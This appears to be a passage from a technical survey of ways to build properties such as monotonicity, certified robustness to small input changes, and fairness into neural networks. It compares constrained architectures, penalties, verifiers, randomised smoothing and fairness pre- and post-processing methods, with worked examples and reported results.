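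If the group is small and the network takes little compute to run, averaging gives the same guarantee with almost no design work. Augmentation is enough when training can cover all the rotations and small inconsistencies do no harm. If objects always arrive upright and orientation helps identify them, it is better not to enforce the symmetry.

An engineer who chooses an exactly symmetric architecture should check that the symmetry covers the right rotations and holds through to the final output. A network built for quarter-turns isn't guaranteed to respect a 45° rotation, and an unconstrained last layer can break the symmetry that the earlier layers preserve.

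## Monotonicity: constrained weights, penalties and verification

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output. As with rotation symmetry, engineers can build this property into the architecture or train for it. The architecture is simpler for monotonicity because it mainly restricts the signs of the weights.

How strictly a model must obey a monotonicity rule depends on its use. A machine's predicted remaining life, for example, should never rise with age. (Flipping the sign of the input turns this decreasing rule into an increasing one.) Francobaldi points out that small violations here do little harm, though larger ones could hide an approaching breakdown. In lending, even one violation could mean refusing someone a loan because they earn more.

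Ordinary training often produces networks that violate monotonicity. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues found in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that a network that predicted fuel economy had counterexamples for 53% of test cars when only engine displacement varied. A heart-disease network had counterexamples for 99% of test patients, with blood pressure and cholesterol as the monotone inputs.

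Plotting the output against one input at a time can miss violations of monotonicity. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on COMPAS, the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. For one person, lowering any one of four inputs, such as prior convictions, never raised the predicted risk of reoffending, but lowering several of them together did.

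### Non-negative weights and the flipped activation

*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces the architectural method to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. If every weight in a layer is zero or positive, raising an input cannot lower any of the layer's sums. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the layer's outputs cannot fall either, and the same argument applies to every later layer. To keep the weights non-negative, training adjusts a number v that can be positive or negative, and the network uses |v| or v² as the weight.

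With ReLU, however, this restriction rules out too many functions. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and stacking nondecreasing convex functions gives another convex function. The network therefore cannot represent min(x, 1), which never decreases but whose slope drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1.

Every convex function differs from min(x, 1) by at least 0.25 somewhere on the interval from 0 to 2. The value of a convex function at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. If the largest error is e, that average is at most 0.5 + e, but the value at 1 must be at least 1 − e, so e is at least 0.25. The straight line 0.25 + 0.5x has a largest error of exactly 0.25, so adding neurons cannot reduce the largest error below that.

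Reflecting the activation solves the problem. The reflection of ReLU is −ReLU(−z), which equals z when z is negative and 0 otherwise. Like ReLU, it never decreases, but it is concave instead of convex. A single reflected neuron can compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). At x = 0.4 it gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and at x = 3 it gives 1 − 0 = 1.

In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) divide each layer's neurons into three groups. The first uses ReLU, the second its reflection, and the third a bounded activation that clips its input to between −1 and 1. In a network with one hidden layer, the first two groups are enough to fit x³, but an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends needs the third. For each input, the engineer specifies whether the output must rise as the input increases, must fall, or is unrestricted. This choice determines any sign constraint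 on that input's first-layer weights. All later layers have non-negative weights. The design needs no extra parameters and also works with smooth relatives of ReLU.

### Four layers are enough

A monotone architecture is a universal approximator if it can come arbitrarily close to any continuous monotone function on a bounded region. Runje and Shankaranarayana proved this for their design, but the number of layers in their proof grows with the number of inputs. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that four layers are enough, however many inputs there are. The activations must never fall and must level off on at least one side, as ReLU does on the left and its reflection does on the right. Either of two designs then works:

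- All weights are non-negative, and the activations level off on alternating sides from one layer to the next.
- All weights are zero or negative, and every layer uses the same activation, such as plain ReLU.

The second design is still monotone despite its negative weights. A negative weight reverses the order of its inputs, but the four layers contain an even number of reversals, which cancel out. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is a plain ReLU neuron with a weight of −1 before it and another after it.

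The proof first builds a ramp from 0 to 1 by applying ReLU after a reflected ReLU, then uses large weights to make the ramp almost a vertical step. Later layers combine such steps into regions and stack the regions like terraces, so the network matches the target at any finite set of points. Between those points, monotonicity keeps the network and the target within the same limits, so a fine enough grid makes them close everywhere. Sartor and colleagues leave open whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, also work.

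Gradient descent may still fail to find a good approximation. With non-positive weights, zero biases and non-negative inputs, every ReLU in the first layer initially outputs zero, so its weights receive no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore designed a layer whose weights can take either sign. Positive weights multiply σ(x) and negative weights multiply σ(−x), where σ is the activation. Both products rise with x, so the layer is monotone whatever its weights.

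### Why penalties drift

A penalty adds a loss term for negative slopes at sampled inputs, without changing the architecture. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, tested several versions on noisy data from a curve that falls slightly in the middle. They ran each method 100 times, enforcing monotonicity at 200 points during training and checking it at 10,000 points afterwards.

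| Method | Runs with no violation found | Mean error on training data |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.092 |
| Adaptive coefficients | 2 | 0.091 |
| Adaptive coefficients plus quadratic penalty | 73 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 | 0.096 |
| Sign-constrained architecture | 100 | 0.085 |

The penalty left small violations at about 0.6% of the points checked. They persist because the penalty is zero wherever the slope is already positive, so the next training step can make the slope negative again. Adaptive coefficients, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend, have the same weakness because they fall to zero where the rule holds.

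Neural slack variables add a second network whose outputs are always positive, and train the slope of the first network to match them. The match is never perfect, so the second network keeps influencing the slope even after the violations have gone. In every run, no violations remained at the 10,000 points checked, but there could still be some between those points. The method also had the largest error. The sign-constrained architecture is provably monotonic and had the smallest error of the enforcement methods.

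### Raising the penalty until a verifier finds no violation

Liu and colleagues combine a penalty with a verifier. They penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs, redrawn at each training step. After training, the verifier searches the whole input region for the lowest slope. If it can't show that this slope is at least zero, they multiply the penalty coefficient by 10 and train again.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope is the sum of the contributions of the neurons that are switched on. The verifier uses a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each neuron is on, and links it to the input by linear inequalities. Finding the lowest slope is then a mixed-integer linear program, which a standard solver can handle. The solver can also stop early with a lower bound on the slope, which proves that the network is monotonic if the bound is not negative.

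The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals min(x, 1) when x is at least 0. Its second neuron contributes −1 to the slope when it is on, so a check of the signs alone would reject the network. But the first neuron is then also on and contributes +1, so the lowest slope is 0 and the network passes verification. The trained networks had many negative contributions like this. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

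The penalty squares the violation and, as in the one-weight model, always left the lowest slope slightly below zero. Liu and colleagues had to add a small positive constant to the formula before networks passed verification.

Verification took less than 4 seconds for 100 hidden neurons on a 48-core computer. Depth is a bigger obstacle, because an exact check needs a variable for every path through the network. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons each give 8,000 paths, too many for current solvers to handle in an hour, according to Liu and colleagues. They therefore split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and require every block to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, since a network can be monotone even if some of its blocks are not. Their final models had between 8,492 and 23,112 parameters, not counting a pretrained image network in one case.

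Francobaldi's table labels this method "certified" and lists its property as local monotonicity, which compares other inputs with a fixed data point. Liu and colleagues describe a check around a single point, but their training loop stops only when the check over the whole input region succeeds. A model that passes has no counterexample in that region, so "guaranteed" and "global" are better labels. However, the loop may never produce such a model, because raising the penalty is not certain to work.

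### COMET: counterexamples in training, an envelope in use

Sivaraman and colleagues built the tool COMET, which Francobaldi's table also labels certified and local. It has a heuristic part and a guaranteed part.

The heuristic part of COMET adds counterexamples to the training data. In each round, a solver finds the inputs whose predictions most strongly violate monotonicity relative to each training point. For numerical predictions, COMET labels a training point and its counterexamples with the average of their current predictions. For classification, it gives the counterexamples the training point's label. This reduced the number of test points with counterexamples by 62% on average. It also improved accuracy, with the squared error on Boston house prices falling from 14.37 to 11.66 when crime rate was the monotone input.

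The guaranteed part corrects outputs while the network is in use. For an input x, the solver searches over all inputs that are no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the rest. COMET returns the network's highest output over that set, which Sivaraman and colleagues call the upper envelope. Suppose the network predicts a price of 200 for a two-room house and 190 for an otherwise identical three-room house. The envelope raises the second prediction to at least 200. Raising a monotone feature of x only enlarges the set, so the highest output cannot fall, and the corrected model is monotone everywhere.

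The drawback is that every prediction needs a solver, which added a few seconds per prediction for a network with three layers of 12 neurons. The time grows with the size of the network. Searching for the worst violation across all inputs, rather than from a given one, took 48 minutes.

### Comparing the routes

Test results are available for all the guaranteed methods, though not on the same datasets. The fuel-economy column gives the mean squared error.

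| Method | Networks it applies to | COMPAS accuracy | Fuel-economy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | Sigmoid networks | 69.3% | 10.31 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | ReLU and its smooth relatives | 69.2% | 8.37 |
| Sartor and colleagues | Activations that level off on one side | 69.5% | 7.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly small ReLU networks | 68.8% | not reported |
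| COMET | Small ReLU networks, including trained ones | not reported | 8.81 |

The figures come from different papers, so small gaps mean little. On COMPAS, the gap between the best and worst methods is about nine people in a test set of 1,235. Liu and colleagues reported a lead of 1.5 points over non-negative weights, which scored 67.3% in their tests. Sartor and colleagues later reported 69.3%, which removes that lead.

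The argument for verification is therefore its flexibility. On chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues reached 66.3% when they trained an image network together with the monotone part, and 62.3% when they kept the image network fixed. But Runje and Shankaranarayana's layers can also take features from any network, as long as the monotone inputs bypass it.

For a new model, the architectural route is usually the better choice. It needs no solver or penalty coefficient, and the four-layer result shows that it need not exclude any useful monotone function. COMET's envelope suits a small ReLU network that is already trained and cannot be replaced. SMiLE, Francobaldi's method for many properties, can also enforce monotonicity. A penalty alone is enough when small violations do no harm. All the guarantees assume exact arithmetic, and 32-bit rounding can break them.

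### Using monotone parts to verify other properties

A monotone function reaches its lowest and highest values over a box of inputs at two opposite corners. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) use this fact to check output limits on networks that are not monotone. Each network is the difference of two monotone networks, g − h. Over a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, its output lies between g(a) − h(b) and g(b) − h(a), so computing these bounds only requires evaluating g and h at a and b.

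The tightness of these bounds depends on how the function is split. For example, the true outputs of 1 − |x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 2 run from 0 to 1. Writing the function as x minus 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 and 1, which is enough to prove that the output stays below 1.5. No split into monotone parts can give a narrower range here, because the function rises by 1 and then falls by 1, and the range must be at least as wide as the sum of the two.

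Fingerhut and colleagues therefore penalise the width of the bounds during training, which brought the width within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. They computed the bounds orders of magnitude faster than CROWN, a standard verifier, or its more precise version, α-CROWN. On deep networks, the bounds were tighter than CROWN's and 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's. Their architecture scored slightly below an ordinary network in six of seven comparisons, although they describe accuracy as unharmed.

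*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses monotone networks to prove that a separate system, such as road traffic, never enters an unsafe state. The network is a barrier certificate, a function that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones. The system stays safe if the function's value can never rise past a threshold between those low and high values.

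Checking this condition normally means covering a huge space of states. But if the system and the certificate are both monotone, the highest value over a box of states occurs at its top corner, so a finite number of checks is enough. Alavi and colleagues proved that a safe monotone system always has a monotone certificate if increasing any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method uses data from a simulator rather than the system's equations, so engineers have to know from the system's physics or structure that it is monotone.

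## Robustness to small input changes: training methods, bounded networks and smoothing

A robust classifier keeps its answer when its input changes slightly, and ordinary training often fails to produce one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard network on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The network gave the right class a large lead over the others, but the lead vanished after a change of length 0.07. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, that is about a third of a brightness level per value, on a scale of 256 levels. An input altered like this to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

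As before, a classifier is robust at x₀ if its answer stays the same within a distance δ, called the radius. The meaning of δ depends on how we measure distance. Researchers usually scale brightness to run from 0 to 1 and use one of two measures:

- The per-value distance (written ℓ∞) is the largest change in any single value. At 8/255, no value may move by more than 8 brightness levels.
- The Euclidean distance (ℓ₂) is the square root of the summed squared changes. A length of 1 allows one value to change by all 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

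### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Suppose a classifier labels one image "dog" and another "cat". We can fade the first image into the second in steps no longer than δ. The label must change at some step. The images before and after that step are within δ of each other, so the classifier is not robust at either.

This argument works for any two inputs with different labels if a chain of small steps connects them. Such a chain always exists if the input space is connected, meaning that it doesn't consist of separate pieces. This proves the earlier claim that only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust everywhere. The claim still holds when brightness is stored in whole levels and δ is 8/255, because 32 steps of at most 8 levels connect any two images.

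The argument applies only when the output jumps from one value to another. A network that predicts a number can be robust everywhere, in the sense that small input changes cause only small output changes. For example, f(x) = x/2 halves any change in its input.

A classifier can also be robust at all the inputs that matter in practice. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that two inputs with different labels can both be robust with radius δ only if they are more than 2δ apart. If real images of dogs and cats are that far apart, the non-robust inputs can all lie between them, where there are no real images. The realistic aim is therefore to certify individual inputs.

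### Adversarial training

Training for robustness replaces the usual loss on each example with the worst loss nearby:

minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of max loss(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over all inputs within δ of x

Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent. The attack changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back to the nearest allowed image if the total change exceeds δ, and repeats. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly.

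The attack may miss the worst input, so the loss on the altered image is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training therefore encourages robustness but does not guarantee it.

It can still work well against known attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way for changes of up to 2/255 to each input value. It classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 72.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. But a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. Ten images is a small sample, and the network may well be robust on many images even where the verifier could not prove it.

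More data and computation improve robustness, but the amounts required are very large. According to Brau and colleagues, the best result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and reaching that accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations.

### Certified training and interval bounds

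Certified training approaches the inner maximum from above. It computes a range that must contain every output the network can give within δ, and trains on the worst case in that range. The simplest way to compute the range is interval bound propagation (IBP). If the inputs to a layer Ax + b lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

A⁺l + A⁻u + b and A⁺u + A⁻l + b

where A⁺ keeps the positive weights and replaces the others with zero, and A⁻ does the same for the negative ones. Because ReLU is monotone, applying it to both ends gives the range after the activation.

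For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the two inner neurons of f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) lie in [0.8, 1.2] and [0.4, 0.6]. The lowest possible difference is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so IBP gives [0.2, 0.8]. But f(x) equals x for positive x, so the true range is [0.4, 0.6]. IBP's interval is three times as wide as the true range because IBP, like the range-tracking verifier described earlier, ignores that both neurons depend on the same x.

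Suppose the classification is correct as long as f(x) is above 0.3. The network is robust on this range, but IBP can't prove it. Training can fix this without changing any output. The network ReLU((1 + b)x) − ReLU(bx) computes the same function for every b ≥ 0, and b = 1 gives the original. IBP's lower bound on the output is 0.4(1 + b) − 0.6b = 0.4 − 0.2b, so reducing b from 1 to 0.4 raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.32, which is enough for a proof. In a large network, however, weights that give tight intervals usually fit the data less well.

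For a classifier, the certified loss combines the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the other classes. Training usually starts with a small δ and increases it gradually, because the intervals are very wide at first.

The verifier CROWN is more precise because it bounds each output by straight-line functions of the input. In the example, both neurons are always switched on, so CROWN subtracts x from 2x and gets the exact range. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final output, which takes less computation than using CROWN throughout.

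Melis and colleagues report that training with plain interval bounds consistently gives better networks than training with tighter linear bounds. They cite work suggesting that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

The leading methods now combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR computes intervals only over a small box around an input found by an attack. MTL-IBP uses the loss α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss). AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss with one that trains the network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the clean ones.

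These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness. Instead, a verifier tries to prove it for individual images after training, and the interval term makes this feasible. When Melis and colleagues reduced α on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, both ordinary and certified accuracy rose at first, but certified accuracy then fell sharply.

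### Lipschitz-bounded networks

We can also certify a prediction using only the scores the network has already computed, if we know how fast those scores can change as the input moves. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd. If every class score is K-Lipschitz, the gap between the top two scores shrinks by at most 2K per unit of distance, so the predicted class cannot change within a distance of gap/(2K).

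GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, turns this into an extra class for "cannot certify". If the network predicts class j, the score of the extra class is

the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)δ over all other classes i

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢ is its Lipschitz bound. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and every bound is 1. For δ = 0.5, the extra class scores 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, which is below 5, so the model returns its answer and the answer is certified. For δ = 1.2, the extra class scores 5.4 and wins, so the model abstains.

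Such a model has a global guarantee. If it certifies answers with radius δ/2, two inputs within δ of each other can never receive different certified answers. The point halfway between them is within δ/2 of both, so it would need both labels.

Leino and colleagues train GloRo with a standard algorithm by treating "cannot certify" as a class that is never correct. The loss then penalises uncertified answers as well as wrong ones, which discourages unnecessarily steep functions.

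It is hard to find a small enough K. The standard bound on K is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. In ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), the first layer stretches distances by up to √5 and the second by up to √2, so the bound is √10, or about 3.2, while the true value is 1. For inputs within 0.1 of 0.5, this bound gives an output range of about [0.18, 0.82], slightly worse than IBP.

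The bound becomes much tighter if every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning it preserves all distances. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this, which mirror the one-weight model from the start. Parseval Networks add a penalty that pulls the matrices towards orthogonality, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the strict bound no longer holds. Other designs compute each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. The third way keeps the weights within the set of orthogonal matrices throughout training.

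Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take this third route in *LipNeXt*. They use a fast approximation for each step, which lets small errors build up, so after every pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, a form of weight projection. This allowed them to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

The approach doesn't yet extend well to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so nothing limits how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

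### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one too large to analyse. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so a small change to the input has little effect on how often each answer appears.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. With two classes, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. A change of length d then reduces the winner's share to

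Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The winner keeps its majority as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

The true share p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample, and this limit has a small chance of being too high. Suppose we accept a 0.1% risk of that, and the network gives the same answer for all 100 noisy copies of an image. The true share could still be as low as 0.933, because 0.933¹⁰⁰ is about 0.001, so the certified radius is only 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to about 1.9, but certifying one image then takes 100,000 runs of the network.

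More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues got 67% accuracy on unaltered images with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

Smoothing, like a Lipschitz-bounded network, limits how fast the output can change, but it does so by adding noise at run time instead of restricting the weights. If p(x) is the share of the vote for a class at input x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any original classifier.

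### How accurate certified classifiers are

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. The table shows leading recent results, with the 2019 smoothing result for reference.

| Images | Size of change | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
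| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 per value | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 Euclidean | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 Euclidean | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 Euclidean | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
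| ImageNet | 1 Euclidean | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 Euclidean | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

Comparing LipNeXt's 81.7% with AD-CERT's 65.1% is misleading because they use different distance measures. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, LipNeXt's Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows each value to change by only 0.65 brightness levels, while AD-CERT's certificates allow every value to change by 2 levels at once. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 models were also trained on extra generated images.

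On ImageNet, smoothing had a higher certified accuracy at distance 1 in 2019 than LipNeXt has in 2026. But smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong and need many runs of the network per image, while LipNeXt's are deterministic and need one.

Making networks provably robust to larger changes lowers their accuracy considerably. At 8/255, the adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues classified 73.6% of clean images correctly, about 20 points more than AD-CERT. Under attack, its lead was only about 5 points (42.0% against 36.7%). Someone who needs accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't need proofs may reasonably prefer the teacher.

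### Problems with the comparisons

Small differences in results between certified training methods may come from tuning. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one combination. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead ran 300 trials per benchmark to search for the best trade-offs each method can reach (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

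Many published results came from under-tuned methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better settings raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by nearly 6 points over the best earlier results, and raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than 1 point each. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's clean and certified accuracy each rose by about 2 points. By comparison, AD-CERT's certified accuracy on these two datasets is on average 0.37 points higher than that of its best comparable rivals, which is too small a lead to show that its training loss is better.

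At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that progress had stalled. Each of the four methods they compared was among the best at some trade-off, including plain IBP, which dates from around 2018. SortNet's better score in the table comes from a specialised Lipschitz architecture. This suggests that changing the architecture may help more at this perturbation size than adjusting the loss again, although one result is weak evidence.

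Researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep them comparable. When they chose settings on separate images, every method's trade-offs became worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably too high, even if the individual proofs are correct.

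The proofs also take time. Checking the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours in total with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify, which matters even more if a model must certify new inputs while in use.

### Heuristic, certified or guaranteed?

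The labels that Francobaldi's thesis gives three of these methods are open to question. It marks randomised smoothing as heuristic, while also mentioning its probabilistic guarantees. Cohen and colleagues call the method certified, and *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) classifies it as probabilistic verification. "Certified" fits better, because smoothing gives each input a radius with a known chance of error, which a heuristic method such as adversarial training does not give for a new input.

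The thesis marks GloRo as guaranteed but also explains that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. Both can be true only because GloRo satisfies a weaker property, in which "cannot certify" counts as agreeing with every class. A model that always abstains satisfies this property perfectly. For the original property, that nearby inputs get the same answer, GloRo is a certified enforcer.

Francobaldi's thesis, which compares SMiLE with CROWN-IBP experimentally, correctly labels CROWN-IBP "certified" but wrongly describes its verifier as complete. Kaulen and colleagues list it among incomplete methods, and Li and colleagues classify linear bounds in general as incomplete.

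The earlier example shows why. For x between −0.2 and 0.6, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is never below 0. Both neurons can be on or off in this range, so CROWN bounds each ReLU with a straight line. It usually chooses ReLU(2x) ≥ 2x and ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75(x + 0.2), which gives a lower bound of 1.25x − 0.15 on the output. At x = −0.2 this bound is −0.4, so the verifier can't confirm that the output stays above −0.1, although it does. The verifier is still sound, so the certificates remain valid.

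### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their main point is that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that the model reads it as a speed limit, that wrong answer may still receive a certificate.

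They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search for adversarial examples. Certificates cover only the chosen distance measure, so they may not cover a slightly rotated photograph, which can be far from the original in both measures used here even though a person sees the same object. People who hear the word "guarantee" may also neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They answer that this benefit could be lost if certificates make people complacent. They also consider the reply that the technology is still meant for specialists who understand its limits, and answer that the specialists' managers and customers may not understand them.

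The first argument is weaker when there is a known limit on what the attacker can change. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most δ, and the model certifies the altered image with a radius of at least δ. The original image is then inside the certified region, so the model gives both images the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the answer may still be wrong.

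The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such a limit on input changes exists. It might exist for small sensor errors, because an engineer can measure how large they get. A limit is much harder to justify when someone can put a sticker on a traffic sign, because nothing forces that person to stay within 8 brightness levels. Even with a known limit, the program that computes the certificate must be free of errors, including rounding errors.

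## Fairness: changing the labels, the training objective or the decisions

"Fairness" covers two kinds of rule. Individual fairness requires that two people, such as loan applicants, get the same answer if they differ only in a protected attribute like gender or race. Group fairness compares rates between groups, for example by requiring a bank to approve the same share of men and women.

Individual fairness is a relational property with k = 2. Q is the condition that x and x′ agree on everything except the protected attributes, and R is f(x) = f(x′). It resembles robustness for pairs of nearby inputs, except that "nearby" means identical apart from protected attributes such as gender or race. A single pair of applicants who differ only in those attributes but get different answers is a counterexample.

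Group fairness, as noted earlier, does not fit the form because it concerns a statistic over a population. Engineers have to estimate that statistic from a sample, and the estimate holds only for people like those in the sample. Three versions are common:

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates.
- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay.
- Equalised odds, or error rate parity, requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay and also among those who would not.

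These versions can conflict. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so it satisfies equalised odds but breaks demographic parity.

### Relabelling and reweighing

Relabelling, also known as "massaging", changes some of the answers in the training data. Suppose a bank's records show that it approved six of ten men and two of ten women. An engineer trains a preliminary model to rank everyone, then relabels the two highest-ranked rejected women as approved and the two lowest-ranked approved men as rejected. Each group now has four approvals, and only borderline cases have changed. Equal approval rates do not ensure that a man and a woman with the same qualifications get the same label, although Francobaldi lists massaging under individual fairness.

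Reweighing keeps the labels and makes some records count more than others in the loss. The weight of a record is

(share of the group × share of the label) / (share of that group and label together)

In the original records, approved women get a weight of (0.5 × 0.4)/0.1 = 2 and approved men get (0.5 × 0.4)/0.3 = 0.67. Rejected men get 1.5 and rejected women 0.75. The weighted approval rate is then 40% in both groups.

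Both methods are heuristic. A model trained on balanced data can still approve the groups at different rates, because its decisions depend on where each person's score falls relative to the cut-off.

In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) measured how such methods change the data. In Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, the share of high earners differed by 19.5 percentage points between two groups. Reweighing reduced the gap to zero. Learned Fair Representations, which recodes each record to hide the protected attribute, was much more destructive. On a German credit dataset, it turned all 300 "bad risk" labels into "good risk", which closed the gap but left no difference between labels for a model to learn.

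Oldfield and colleagues also found that a third method, Disparate Impact Remover, barely changed the gap. But this method changes people's features, and the gap depends only on their labels, so the test could not have shown an improvement.

### Penalties and constraints in training

A fairness penalty adds λ times the gap between groups to the loss. A constraint sets the largest acceptable gap, and the algorithm finds λ. Exponentiated gradient, a popular method of this kind, treats training as a game in which one player adjusts the model to lower the loss and the other raises the penalty while the gap is too large. The changing penalty is similar to the adaptive coefficient in the one-weight model.

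Approval rates are hard to train on because a small change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so the gradient is usually zero. Many penalties instead compare the groups' average scores, which can match even when approval rates differ. Suppose two men both score 0.6, while two women score 0.9 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero, but a cut-off of 0.55 approves both men and only one woman. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, therefore measures fairness on both scores and decisions.

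### Separate cut-offs for each group

Post-processing changes how a model's scores become decisions, without changing the model. Suppose a model estimates each applicant's probability of repaying. The applicants in group A score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and those in group B score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Cut-off | Approved from A | Approved from B | Expected correct decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
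| 0.55 for everyone | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.65 for A, 0.45 for B | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.5 | 5.6 |

In the last column, we assume that the scores are accurate, so approving someone who scores 0.9 is right with probability 0.9, and rejecting someone who scores 0.2 is right with probability 0.8. Separate cut-offs achieve demographic parity but reduce the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2. No rule with equal approval rates does better in this example.

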